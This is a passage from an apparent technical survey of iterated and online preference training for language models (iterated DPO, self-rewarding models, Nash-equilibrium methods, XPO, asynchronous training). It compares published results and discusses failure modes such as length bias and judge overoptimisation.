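
Pairing the best response with the worst makes rare good responses count for more. In the earlier three-response example, only about 2% of random pairs compare the best response, C, with another. If the policy writes eight responses per prompt and the judge picks the best and worst, C is in the pair whenever it appears among the eight, which happens for about 8% of prompts. That share grows to about 60% once C's probability has risen from 0.01 to its optimal value of 0.11.

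The drawback is that these labels don't record how close the scores were. If the reward model's top-scoring response is always labeled the winner, a lead of 0.1 gives the same label as a lead of 3. DPO's loss on such labels keeps falling as the policy raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, so the number of updates affects how far the policy moves.

### The first experiments

In December 2023, Xu, Lee and colleagues tested what they called Iterative DPO on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions, in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 10,000 human comparisons. The trained model then wrote four responses to each of 20,000 other prompts, and AlpacaFarm's frozen reward model picked the best and worst to form a new pair. For the second round, they started again from the supervised model and trained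 it on the old and new pairs together.

The second round of DPO raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model from 50.2% to 53.6%, averaged over three runs and judged by a language model. AlpacaFarm's PPO model reached 48.5%. A second round also raised the win rate of the paper's main method, the Pairwise Cringe Loss, from 52.0% to 54.7%. This loss makes the winning response more likely and pushes the probability of each token in the losing response below that of a plausible alternative. Its effect weakens once the winning response is much more likely than the losing one. The second round used 20,000 new prompts as well as new responses, so the gains can't be attributed solely to sampling from a newer policy.

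Xiong and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in the same month. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with offline DPO and with an iterated version, using about 77,000 labels for each from the same 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM. The offline version used only pairs of responses from the starting model. The iterated version began with 25,000 of those pairs and collected the other 52,000 over three rounds, each time comparing a response from the current policy with one from the starting model. It finished with an average reward of 2.67, against 2.15 for offline DPO. When GPT-4 compared their responses to 100 prompts, the iterated version won 42, lost 13 and tied 45.

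Another method in the same experiment did almost as well without any new labels from UltraRM. It replaced UltraRM with a reward model trained on the offline comparisons, used that model to select and label new responses in several steps, and reached an average reward of 2.59. New responses therefore seem to have brought most of the improvement here, and new UltraRM labels only a little more. The GPT-4 evaluations were less clear. In them, the version with new UltraRM labels did better on prompts like those in training, but the two versions were rated about equally on other prompts.

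Xiong and colleagues also worked out which policies should generate the two responses in a pair. One response comes from a "main agent", the best policy according to all the comparisons so far. The other comes from an "enhancer", chosen to make the comparison informative. If the initial dataset already covers good responses, the starting model can serve as the enhancer. Otherwise, the enhancer should favour responses whose quality relative to the main agent's is most uncertain, but it should differ from the main agent only as much as the expected information justifies.

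If the reward depends linearly on d known features, they prove that this scheme can get within ε of the best achievable value of the objective using on the order of d²/ε² comparisons. It needs no initial dataset, but it takes about d rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is far more than the three rounds people run in practice.

No one can calculate the required uncertainty exactly for a neural network, either. The practical version uses best-of-n sampling as the enhancer, which explores much less. With n = 8, the enhancer's KL divergence from the main agent is at most log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2. It can pick out good responses that the main agent rarely writes, but not ones the main agent never writes.

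The paper's best-known result is a length-controlled win rate of 34.79% on AlpacaEval 2, from a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral. In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with its own, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. Three rounds of training brought the model to 24.17%. Reaching 34.79% also required a stronger reward model, a filtered set of prompts and additional prompts written by ChatGPT, so the published figure doesn't measure the effect of iteration alone.

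Snorkel AI released another early version in 2024, developed by Hoang Tran, Chris Glaze and Braden Hancock. Its judge was PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that compares two responses directly. Dong and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% for the Snorkel model, which suggests that a judge can be much smaller than the policy and still provide useful labels.

### A policy that grades itself

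Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the separate judge. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A fixed model then wrote new prompts, and the fine-tuned policy wrote four responses to each. The same policy graded every response three times on a five-point scale, and the responses with the highest and lowest average grades formed a preference pair. This gave about 4,000 pairs for the first round of DPO and 7,000 for the second. The paper's three iterations include the supervised stage.

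The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, without length control, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The policy also improved slightly as a judge, agreeing with human rankings 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%, although the new training pairs contained no grading examples. The way the researchers set up the judge made a much larger difference. Before they trained on grading examples, agreement was 65.1%, and with a differently worded grading prompt it was only 26.6%.

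However, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds of self-grading. The researchers suggest that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly at maths, and has the model judge each step of its reasoning instead of only the finished response.

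A simple calculation shows how self-grading can go wrong. In the version of the procedure that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the policy's reward for a response is the log-probability it already gives that response, and each round uses the current policy as the reference. If every round solves the problem exactly, the next policy is

π_next(y | x) = π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Starting from 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 for A, B and C, three rounds give A about 97%, even though A is the worst response. Such training can help only if the starting policy already tends to prefer good responses. Yuan and colleagues' written grading instructions can correct some wrong preferences, but the judge and the writer still share the same weaknesses.

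### Checking answers instead

For problems with known answers, a program can provide the labels. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. Solutions whose final answer matched the recorded one were winners, and the rest were losers. The program checked only the final answer, so a solution that reached it through faulty reasoning also counted as a winner. Combining winners with losers gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round.

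They added a term to the DPO loss that makes the winning solution more likely:

−α × log π(winner | x) / length of the winner

They set α to 1. The term counters DPO's tendency to make both responses in a pair less likely, which is especially harmful when the winner is a correct chain of reasoning. With the term, winning solutions became more likely during training. One round with it raised accuracy on the test problems from 55.6% to 73.1%, while DPO on the same pairs reached 61.8%.

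Three more rounds raised accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. To test whether the extra data explained the gains, the researchers trained for one round on twice as many pairs from the original model. This gave 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds. Since the prompts and labelling method stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that updating the policy before sampling again helps.

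*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) tested the extra loss term in three rounds of DPO on maths problems that the model solves over several turns, and found that it lowered performance. According to the paper, the term helps when the supervised model has not yet learned its training data well, but otherwise it may make the policy's responses too similar.

### The open recipe and its choice of judge

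In May 2024, Dong and colleagues published a recipe for iterated DPO with their code, data and models. They did their own supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then ran three rounds of DPO with 20,000 prompts each. They sampled half the policy's responses at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7 to increase variety, and used a reward model trained on public preference datasets to select the best and worst response to each prompt. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10.2% for the supervised model, 22.5% after offline DPO and 31.3% after iterated DPO. Scores on academic tests of knowledge, maths and coding differed little between the offline and iterated DPO models.

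The researchers had also trained a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts which is better. It was more accurate than the reward model on reasoning (94.7% compared with 86.4%) and about equally accurate elsewhere. They still chose the reward model, partly because it needs less computation. Scoring eight responses takes eight evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes 28.

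Replacing the reward model with UltraRM cut the win rate from 31.3% to 20.7%, below the result for offline DPO. UltraRM had a stronger bias toward long responses and scored reasoning less accurately. Sampling from the latest policy therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, because a poor reward model can cancel the benefit.

### Rounds based on win rates

Two other methods replace the reward with a response's win rate against the current policy. They can therefore handle circular preferences, where response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. None of the three is best, but a policy that produces each a third of the time wins at least half its comparisons against any opponent. In game theory, such a policy is called a Nash equilibrium.

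Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), the method of Rosset and colleagues, aims at this equilibrium with the update

π_next(y | x) = π(y | x) × e^(w(x, y)/η) / Z(x)

where w is the win rate against the current policy π, and η controls the size of the step. In the three-response example, with choices following the Bradley-Terry model, the initial win rates are about 41% for A, 63% for B and 92% for C. As the policy writes C more often, C increasingly competes against itself, and its win rate falls towards 50%.

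Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) uses the same win rates in a different loss. In the algorithm that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out, the policy writes several responses and a judge estimates their win rates. Training then fits

log(π_next(y | x) / π(y | x)) ≈ η × (w(x, y) − 1/2)

Here a larger η means a larger step. Training makes a response more likely if it wins more than half the time and less likely if it wins less than half. SPPO can therefore use how often a response wins, which is lost when responses are reduced to best-and-worst pairs.

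The practical version of DNO is closer to ordinary iterated DPO. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo grades five responses from the policy and one of its own on a six-point scale. A winner must score at least five, and the loser must score at least two points less, or one point less if the policy wrote the winner. The filter is partly meant to justify using DPO's loss. Win rates differ by at most one, so the exact method's target preference never exceeds sigmoid(1), or about 73%, while DPO's target is always 100%. Rosset and colleagues rescale the rewards and drop pairs with similar scores to narrow this gap.

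Three rounds of training on a 7-billion-parameter model gave a length-controlled win rate of 22.6%, compared with 19.5% for offline DPO. The researchers then pooled the pairs from all three rounds, most of which came from later versions of the model, and trained the original model on them in random order. Without length control, the resulting model's win rate was about 18%, compared with 25% for the model trained in rounds. But the pooled version did better on MT-Bench, a smaller test with 80 questions.

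Tsai and colleagues reimplemented the method using GPT-4o as the judge. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and from 6.8% to 18.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. When larger open-weight models from the same families replaced GPT-4o as the judge, the gain was 62% as large for the Llama model and 82% as large for the Mistral model.

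In a separate set of Llama runs, leaving out GPT-4o's own responses lowered the win rate by seven points. Those responses are examples from a stronger model, which the policy's own samples cannot provide. Varying the number of samples per prompt from one to seven changed the win rate by at most about two points, with no clear trend.

These numbers come from single runs. GPT-4o provided responses, labels and the final evaluation, so some of the improvement may be the model writing more like GPT-4o. The researchers also did not run offline DPO for the same amount of training on only the first round's pairs, so the experiment does not show how much the later rounds added beyond the effect of extra training.

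### Which policy to use as the reference

In iterated DPO, developers can keep the original supervised model as the reference policy or replace it each round with the latest policy. The two choices lead to very different results, even with perfect labels.

In the earlier three-response example, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and β = 1. If the reference stays fixed and every round finds the exact solution, the first round gives the optimal probabilities of 0.32, 0.57 and 0.11. Later rounds solve the same problem, so the probabilities don't change. In practice, later rounds still help because they supply the comparisons with C that the first round mostly lacked.

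If the reference is reset, each round multiplies the latest probabilities by e^(r/β) again. After T rounds, the policy is

π_T(y | x) = π_0(y | x) × e^(T × r(x, y)/β) / Z_T(x)

where π_0 is the starting policy and Z_T(x) rescales the total to one. The table follows the example through three rounds. Its last column gives the original KL-penalised objective.

| Rounds with a reset reference | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the starting policy | Original objective |
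|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 2.80 | 3.92 | −1.12 |

Three rounds with β = 1 have the same effect as one round with β = 1/3. Each reset of the reference therefore weakens the KL penalty further, even though β never changes. Xiong and colleagues make a similar point when they compare this approach to methods that maximise reward without a penalty.

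If the rewards are right, the developers may want this, since C is the best response. But resetting the reference amplifies the judge's mistakes in the same way as its correct preferences. If the judge is wrong about C, and C's true reward is −3, the average true reward is 0.25 with the fixed reference and −2.63 after three rounds with a reset reference.

The published methods use both approaches:

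| Method | Judge | Reference policy in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Frozen reward model | Not stated |
| Xiong and colleagues | Reward model | Original supervised model |
| Dong and colleagues | Reward model | Original supervised model |
| Snorkel's model | Small preference model | Previous round's policy |
| Yuan and colleagues | The policy itself | Probably the previous round's policy, where training starts |
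| Pang and colleagues | Known answers | Previous round's policy |
| Rosset and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Previous round's policy |
| SPPO | Small preference model | Previous round's policy |

The model that training starts from can be chosen separately from the reference. Dong and colleagues start each round from the latest policy but keep measuring its distance from the original one. They found that this halved the training time compared with restarting from the original each round, with no loss of performance. The methods also differ in their models, prompts and judges, so we can't tell from their benchmark scores which reference is better.

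### Responses that keep getting longer

Almost every group that reported response lengths saw them grow. The table gives average lengths in characters on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Before DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | – |
| DNO with Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 |
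| DNO with Mistral, 7 billion | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 |

Longer answers can be more informative, but judges also tend to favour length for its own sake. Even a slight bias of this kind makes the longer response win more often. The policy then learns to write longer responses, and the next round repeats the comparison among those. Offline training sometimes produces responses nearly as long. In Xiong and colleagues' controlled experiment, average length rose from 161 to 263 between the first and third rounds, while offline DPO reached 241.

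One remedy is to penalise length in the reward. Dong and colleagues subtracted 0.001 per character, so a response 500 characters longer needed an extra half point to win. This reduced the average response length on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 656 to 382 and raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.3% to 38.1%. The win rate on Arena-Hard, which had no correction for length, fell from 29.1% to 22.1%. Iterative length-regularised DPO, another variant from 2024, puts the length penalty in the DPO loss instead.

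Length control in the evaluation does not fully solve the problem either. It relies on a statistical model of how length affects the judge, and Tsai and colleagues did not check that this model holds for responses as long as theirs. In their Llama experiments, removing GPT-4o's responses hardly changed the unadjusted win rates, so the seven-point loss depends almost entirely on the length adjustment.

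### Judges that fall behind and gains that fade

The judge's other errors can build up as well. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) compared several rounds of SPPO, DPO and a related method called IPO, all with PairRM as the judge. PairRM scored each new version above the one before, but all three methods declined on measures of general performance after the first or second round. This resembles the overoptimisation that PPO produces with a frozen reward model, and new responses do not prevent it if the same judge keeps labelling them.

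Self-rewarding training can have this problem too, if the model's responses improve faster than its judgments. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a remedy called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own judgments. DPO then trains it on pairs of better and worse judgments as well as pairs of responses. This can make the judge more consistent, but it adds no outside evidence about what people prefer.

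Even with reliable labels, the gains shrink over successive rounds. In Pang and colleagues' maths experiment, accuracy rose by 17.5 percentage points in the first round, then by 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5. They reused the same problems in every round, and a policy that already solves most of them gives DPO less to learn from. If each attempt at a problem has a 95% chance of being correct, for instance, all 30 solutions sampled for that problem will be correct about 21% of the time, leaving no wrong answer to pair with a correct one. The researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 in the last two rounds, hoping to get enough wrong answers.

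New prompts can extend the improvement. Rosset and colleagues ran six rounds of DNO with a different set of about 100,000 prompts in each, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 33.1%, though the sixth round added only one percentage point. The MT-Bench score, however, peaked at 7.42 after the second round and fell to 6.97 by the sixth.

Policies can also lose good behaviors that the latest pairs no longer reinforce. To reduce this risk, DNO adds some old pairs to each round, up to 30% of those from the previous round and 15% of those from the round before that. In Tsai and colleagues' closest comparison, removing the old pairs lowered the length-controlled win rate by about ten points and the ordinary win rate by 3.5 points.

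Mixing the sources of new responses may help too. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 51.2% on the MATH benchmark when its training responses came from a mixture of policies, and 49.5% with purely on-policy sampling. The difference is small, but it suggests that when training already runs in rounds, more strictly on-policy data is not always better.

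## Online DPO: new pairs at every update

Online DPO shortens each round of collecting pairs and training on them to a single update. Guo and colleagues used a language model as the judge, so nobody had to label responses during training or fit a reward model beforehand.

### One update

Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. A separate language model, the labeller, reads the prompt, both responses and some written instructions, and picks the better response.
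3. A preference loss turns these 128 labels into one update of the policy.

The labeller answers "1" or "2", and the system reads the probability the labeller gives each answer. Language models often favour whichever response comes first, so the system repeats the query with the order reversed and averages the results.

The method works with several losses. They all depend on the margin h, which measures how far training has raised the winner relative to the loser:

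h = log(π(winner | x) / π_ref(winner | x)) − log(π(loser | x) / π_ref(loser | x))

| Loss | Formula | Effect of a growing margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log sigmoid(βh) | The loss keeps falling, ever more slowly |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βh) | The loss reaches zero at h = 1/β and stays there |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2β))² | The loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β) and then rises |

Azar and colleagues introduced Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) in 2023 as an offline method. With β = 0.1, SLiC stops increasing the margin once it reaches 10, while IPO reduces the margin once it passes 5.

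Each update also changes which responses the policy generates next. Guo and colleagues leave this effect out of the gradient and treat each pair as if it had come from a stored dataset, so existing code for the offline losses needs little change.

### What human raters preferred

The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the three PaLM 2 models in the study, and the labeller was PaLM 2-L, the largest. The tasks were Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The offline versions trained on the human comparisons in these datasets, while the online versions used only the prompts. Three raters then judged the responses and scored them from 1 to 5:

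| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 64% | 29% | 8% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 59% | 21% | 20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60% | 36% | 4% | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Summaries, IPO | 65% | 31% | 4% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71% | 27% | 2% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

In a four-way comparison, raters preferred the summaries from online DPO 58% of the time, from offline DPO 7%, from RLHF 6%, and from reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's labels 3%. The rest were ties. Online DPO wrote longer summaries, but raters also scored them higher than other methods' summaries of similar length.

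These comparisons change the labels as well as the responses, and most of the advantage on summaries came from having a much stronger model give the labels. With Gemini Pro as the judge, online DPO's summaries beat offline DPO's 82% of the time when PaLM 2-L was the labeller, 47% with PaLM 2-S, and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy. Human raters scored the PaLM 2-XS version about level with offline DPO, at 3.41 against 3.46.

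The improvement can't come entirely from copying a stronger model's preferences, though. On helpfulness, a PaLM 2-S policy trained with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as its labeller still beat offline DPO 59% of the time. Judging two answers is easier than writing a good one, which may be why a weaker model can help.

Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with labels from the frozen reward model they had used for reinforcement learning. This version did better than reinforcement learning, but won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with labels directly from PaLM 2-L. They suspect that the reward model generalised poorly as the policy's responses changed.

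Rewriting the labeller's instructions changes what the policy learns, without new human data or retraining a reward model. On the helpfulness task, the original instructions led to responses of about 120 tokens. Asking the labeller to prefer "helpful and short" responses reduced this to about 90, and "helpful and very short" to about 40. Quality also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and then 3.26, barely above the supervised model's 3.19. This makes the policy easy to adjust, but also easy to distort with a badly worded instruction.

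### What it shares with PPO

Like PPO, online DPO trains on responses from the current policy and gets an automatic judgment of each. It does not need PPO's value model, because the comparison with the other response shows whether a response did better than expected. It still needs the reference policy, and it has to generate two responses per prompt.

Online DPO does not divide credit within a response. The update multiplies the log-probability of the whole winner by a single weight, β × sigmoid(−βh), so every token in the winner gets that weight and every token in the loser gets its negative. If an explanation of the tides loses because of one false sentence, the update also counts against its good sentences. PPO's per-token advantages can in principle single out the false sentence, if the value model is accurate enough.

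Reinforcement learning can also use a language model's judgments directly. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* describes one such method, direct-RLAIF, in which an off-the-shelf language model supplies the reward.

### Replacing the score with a win rate

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model that compares two responses directly, because scores cannot represent circular preferences.

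They illustrate the difference with three groups of people and three responses, X, Y and Z. Suppose 30% of people prefer Y to X, 35% prefer X to Z, 35% prefer Z to Y, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. Then Y beats X 65% of the time, X beats Z 67.5% of the time and Z beats Y 67.5% of the time. A reward model trained equally on all the pairs scores X slightly above the others, so maximising reward alone gives a policy that always writes X, even though Y usually beats it. If the first group grew to just over a third of the population, with the other two equal in size, the policy would switch to always writing Y.

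The Nash equilibrium policy produces X and Y 35% of the time each and Z 30% of the time. No other policy can beat it on average, and its probabilities shift only slightly when the population does. That seems fairer to the three groups, although each reader still gets whichever response the policy samples.

Munos and colleagues add that a reward model depends on which responses it was trained on. In this example, a reward model whose training data rarely included Z would rank Y above X. A preference model avoids this problem in principle because it learns the preference for each pair separately. But with limited data, it can still be wrong about pairs unlike those in its training data.

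*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found, as Dong and colleagues did, that a preference model judged reasoning more accurately than a reward model. The paper also cites the roughly 70% accuracy of typical reward models as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model is too simple. This is weaker evidence, because people agree with each other only about 70% of the time.

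### Learning by playing against itself

To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues treat training as a game between two policies. Each receives its win rate against the other, less a KL penalty for its own distance from the reference policy. Their algorithm, Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent), samples one response y from the current policy and another, y′, from an opponent. It then reinforces y in proportion to

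P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, with probabilities proportional to

π(y | x)^(1 − m) × π_ref(y | x)^m

The policy plays against itself when m = 0 and against the reference policy when m = 1. Values in between keep the opponent from drifting as far as the policy does, without storing old policies.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, show that IPO reaches the same equilibrium if the current policy writes both responses. IPO's squared loss explains why. If people prefer one response to another with probability p, the margin that minimises the average loss on that pair is

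(p − 1/2) / β

For DPO, it is log(p / (1 − p)) / β. With p = 75% and β = 0.1, IPO aims for a margin of 2.5 and DPO for 11. As p approaches 100%, IPO's target rises only to 5 and DPO's grows without limit. When preferences are circular, no policy can meet the target for every pair, and the squared loss settles on a compromise based on average win rates:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(P(y beats π)/β) / Z(x)

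Here P(y beats π) is the win rate of y against the policy's own responses. Because the policy appears on both sides, it is the best reply to itself and therefore an equilibrium of the game. The average update of online IPO also points in the same direction as the self-play update. Online DPO generally lacks this property, although it still has the usual RLHF solution when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

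IPO-MD combines the two ideas by sampling both responses from the Nash-MD mixture. Sampling from the exact mixture of two language models is infeasible, so the code approximates it by mixing their predictions one token at a time.

Calandriello and colleagues compared online versions of all these methods on summarising news articles, with a 770-million-parameter policy, 3-billion-parameter preference and reward models, and PaLM 2 as the judge. They trained each method three times:

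| Opponent | Online IPO's win rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% | 2.4 |
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 3.8 |
| Online SLiC | 60.8% | 2.5 |
| Nash-MD | 62.1% | 3.0 |
| Policy gradient with a reward model | 79.1% | 1.2 |

Online IPO and IPO-MD clearly outperformed the other methods here. Nash-MD aims at the same kind of solution as IPO-MD, so its poor result suggests that the form of the update matters as much as the theory behind it. Calandriello and colleagues point out that Nash-MD adjusts only one response per comparison, whereas IPO learns from both. The reinforcement learning baseline in the last row is harder to interpret because it used a simple policy gradient instead of PPO and had a narrower hyperparameter search.

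*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that online IPO converges with high probability, but its analysis also identifies a possible instability. A modified method called Nash Prox is meant to remove it.

Munos and colleagues take the preference model as given, while Ye and colleagues also ask how much data it takes to learn one. For offline data, their bound on the shortfall grows with the square root of a coverage coefficient, which they doubt is small in practice. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the 7-billion- and 2-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models from the same Gemma family. They therefore query the judge during training, using one policy that tries to win and another that chooses informative comparisons, as in the scheme of Xiong and colleagues.

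### Looking for responses the policy rarely writes

Sampling from the current policy improves coverage only of responses the policy is already likely to produce. If an excellent response has a probability of one in a million, there is only an 18% chance that it will appear in 100,000 pairs. Until it appears, it cannot be labelled, and the policy can learn to produce it only by generalising from other responses.

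Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail badly. In their counterexample there are just two responses, and the reference policy rarely writes the better one. With constant probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 short of the best objective for as many as

½ × e^(1/(8β))

comparisons. With β = 0.05 that is only about six comparisons, but with β = 0.01 it is about 134,000. The same argument applies to iterated DPO. With a small β, the optimal policy can favour a response that the reference policy almost never produces.

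Their method, XPO, makes two changes. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. The loss also gains an extra term:

DPO loss on all pairs so far + α × (sum of log π(y′ | x) over the reference policy's responses y′)

Minimising the new term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy typically writes, which leaves more probability for ones it rarely writes. The positive number α sets the strength of this effect.

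In the earlier three-response example, comparisons between A and B left the probability of C undetermined. DPO's loss was the same whether that probability was 0, 0.11 or 0.90. XPO's extra term favours 0.90, because that policy gives A and B the least probability. The policy then writes C often, and the judge compares it with the reference policy's responses. If C is good, the policy has found a response that DPO might have missed. If it is bad, the new labels push its probability back down. Reinforcement learning researchers call this approach optimism in the face of uncertainty, because it treats an untested option as good until the results show otherwise.

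Xie and colleagues prove that XPO gets within ε of the best objective after a number of comparisons roughly proportional to

C_cov × log|Π| / ε²

where |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent. The coverability C_cov measures how well the best possible dataset could cover all these policies at once. In the three-response example, a dataset with equal shares of A, B and C would give C_cov a value of at most 3, compared with 100 for data from the reference policy. Poor coverage by the starting model therefore no longer ruins the guarantee.

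The guarantee is less practical than it looks. The formula leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. For a range of 3, this factor is about e¹², or 160,000. Xie and colleagues note that earlier guarantees based on the Bradley-Terry model also contain a factor that grows exponentially with this range. Coverability is small for language models only if the possible policies have a lot in common. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a loss that gets harder to minimise as β shrinks.

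Xie and colleagues tested XPO in three large rounds, using the starting model, prompts and preference model from Dong and colleagues' recipe but only two responses per prompt. XPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4%, versus 27.3% without its bonus, and its Arena-Hard score was 27.2, versus 24.9. They warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change win rates by three or four points, so these gains may be noise. Two other groups independently proposed similar bonuses at about the same time.

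### How old the samples may be

Generating new responses for every update is slow. The software that trains language models generates text slowly. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that a dedicated generation library was twelve times as fast with a 7-billion-parameter model. If some GPUs generate and others train, each group sits idle while it waits for the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that one unusually long answer can also hold up a whole batch.

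Asynchronous training keeps both groups busy by having a copy of the policy generate the next batch while the policy trains on the current one. The responses are therefore always slightly out of date. To test how much this matters, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the policy generate enough responses for N updates at a time, with N between 1 and 64. Each run had 256 updates on Reddit summaries. A frozen reward model provided the labels, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model judged the results.

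With PPO, N = 2 did about as well as N = 1, but larger values lowered the final win rate. At any given KL divergence, the policy still did about as well as with fresh samples, so staleness mostly slowed PPO down.

Online DPO tolerated old samples best, and at N = 64 it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. With 256 updates, N = 64 means generating data only four times, so this setting is effectively iterated DPO with four short rounds. Part of the difference is probably that DPO's loss makes sense for pairs from any source, whereas PPO's update relies on the policy having changed little since it generated the response. Simply having two responses per prompt does not explain the difference, because fine-tuning on the better of two samples handled old samples badly.

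Larger policies also lost less performance at high N. At 410 million parameters, N = 16 and N = 32 ended far from the best results, while at 2.8 billion even N = 64 came close. Enlarging the reward model instead did not help.

In their asynchronous runs, the responses were one update old, and online DPO lost nothing measurable. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot matched the synchronous version's 57.2% win rate against human-written answers in 38% less time. On the GSM8K maths problems, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 52.6%, compared with 52.2% for synchronous training, in 41% less time. (The paper calls the second result 68% faster, because there it compares speeds.)

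When generation was faster than training, Noukhovitch and colleagues used the spare capacity to generate four responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. This reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training, but the policy ended further from the reference policy.

Much of the newer work on stale samples concerns GRPO and similar reinforcement learning methods. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the trouble to importance weights, which Ackermann and colleagues also found hard to use. As samples age, a few weights dominate. If one response in a batch of 100 has 99 times the weight of each other response, the batch carries about as much information as four equally weighted responses. The paper's method makes smaller updates when this happens, and it stayed stable with samples up to 128 steps old.

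Strictly fresh samples may therefore matter less than the early experiments with PPO suggested. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports an off-policy method that equals or beats GRPO on competition maths and coding. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* reports another that performs better than online DPO, with speedups of at least four times. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) avoids the trade-off by overlapping generation and training while keeping every sample strictly on-policy. These results come mostly from tasks with checkable answers, where the judge stays reliable however far the policy moves.

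### Making fresh labels cheaper

Guo and colleagues saw a clear change in behaviour only after about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 samples. Labelling that many samples is practical for a language model but not for an expert, and it is far too much work for one user who wants a personalised model.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tries to limit the number of expert judgments needed. A proxy model labels the policy's responses in place of an expert until the policy starts to overoptimise. Training then stops, an expert comments on a small number of new responses, and the comments go into the proxy's prompt or fine-tuning data before training resumes. This is close to the batched scheme Ziegler and colleagues proposed in 2019, except that the expert writes explanations instead of only picking a winner, so each judgment carries more information.

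In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for alignment research experiments. Another copy of Haiku was the proxy, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 took the place of the expert. Training directly on Opus's scores served as the upper limit, and training on Haiku's unaided scores served as the baseline. Using a model as the expert makes the upper limit measurable, but the experiment doesn't show whether human experts' comments would correct the proxy equally well.

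## Experiments comparing offline, iterated and online training

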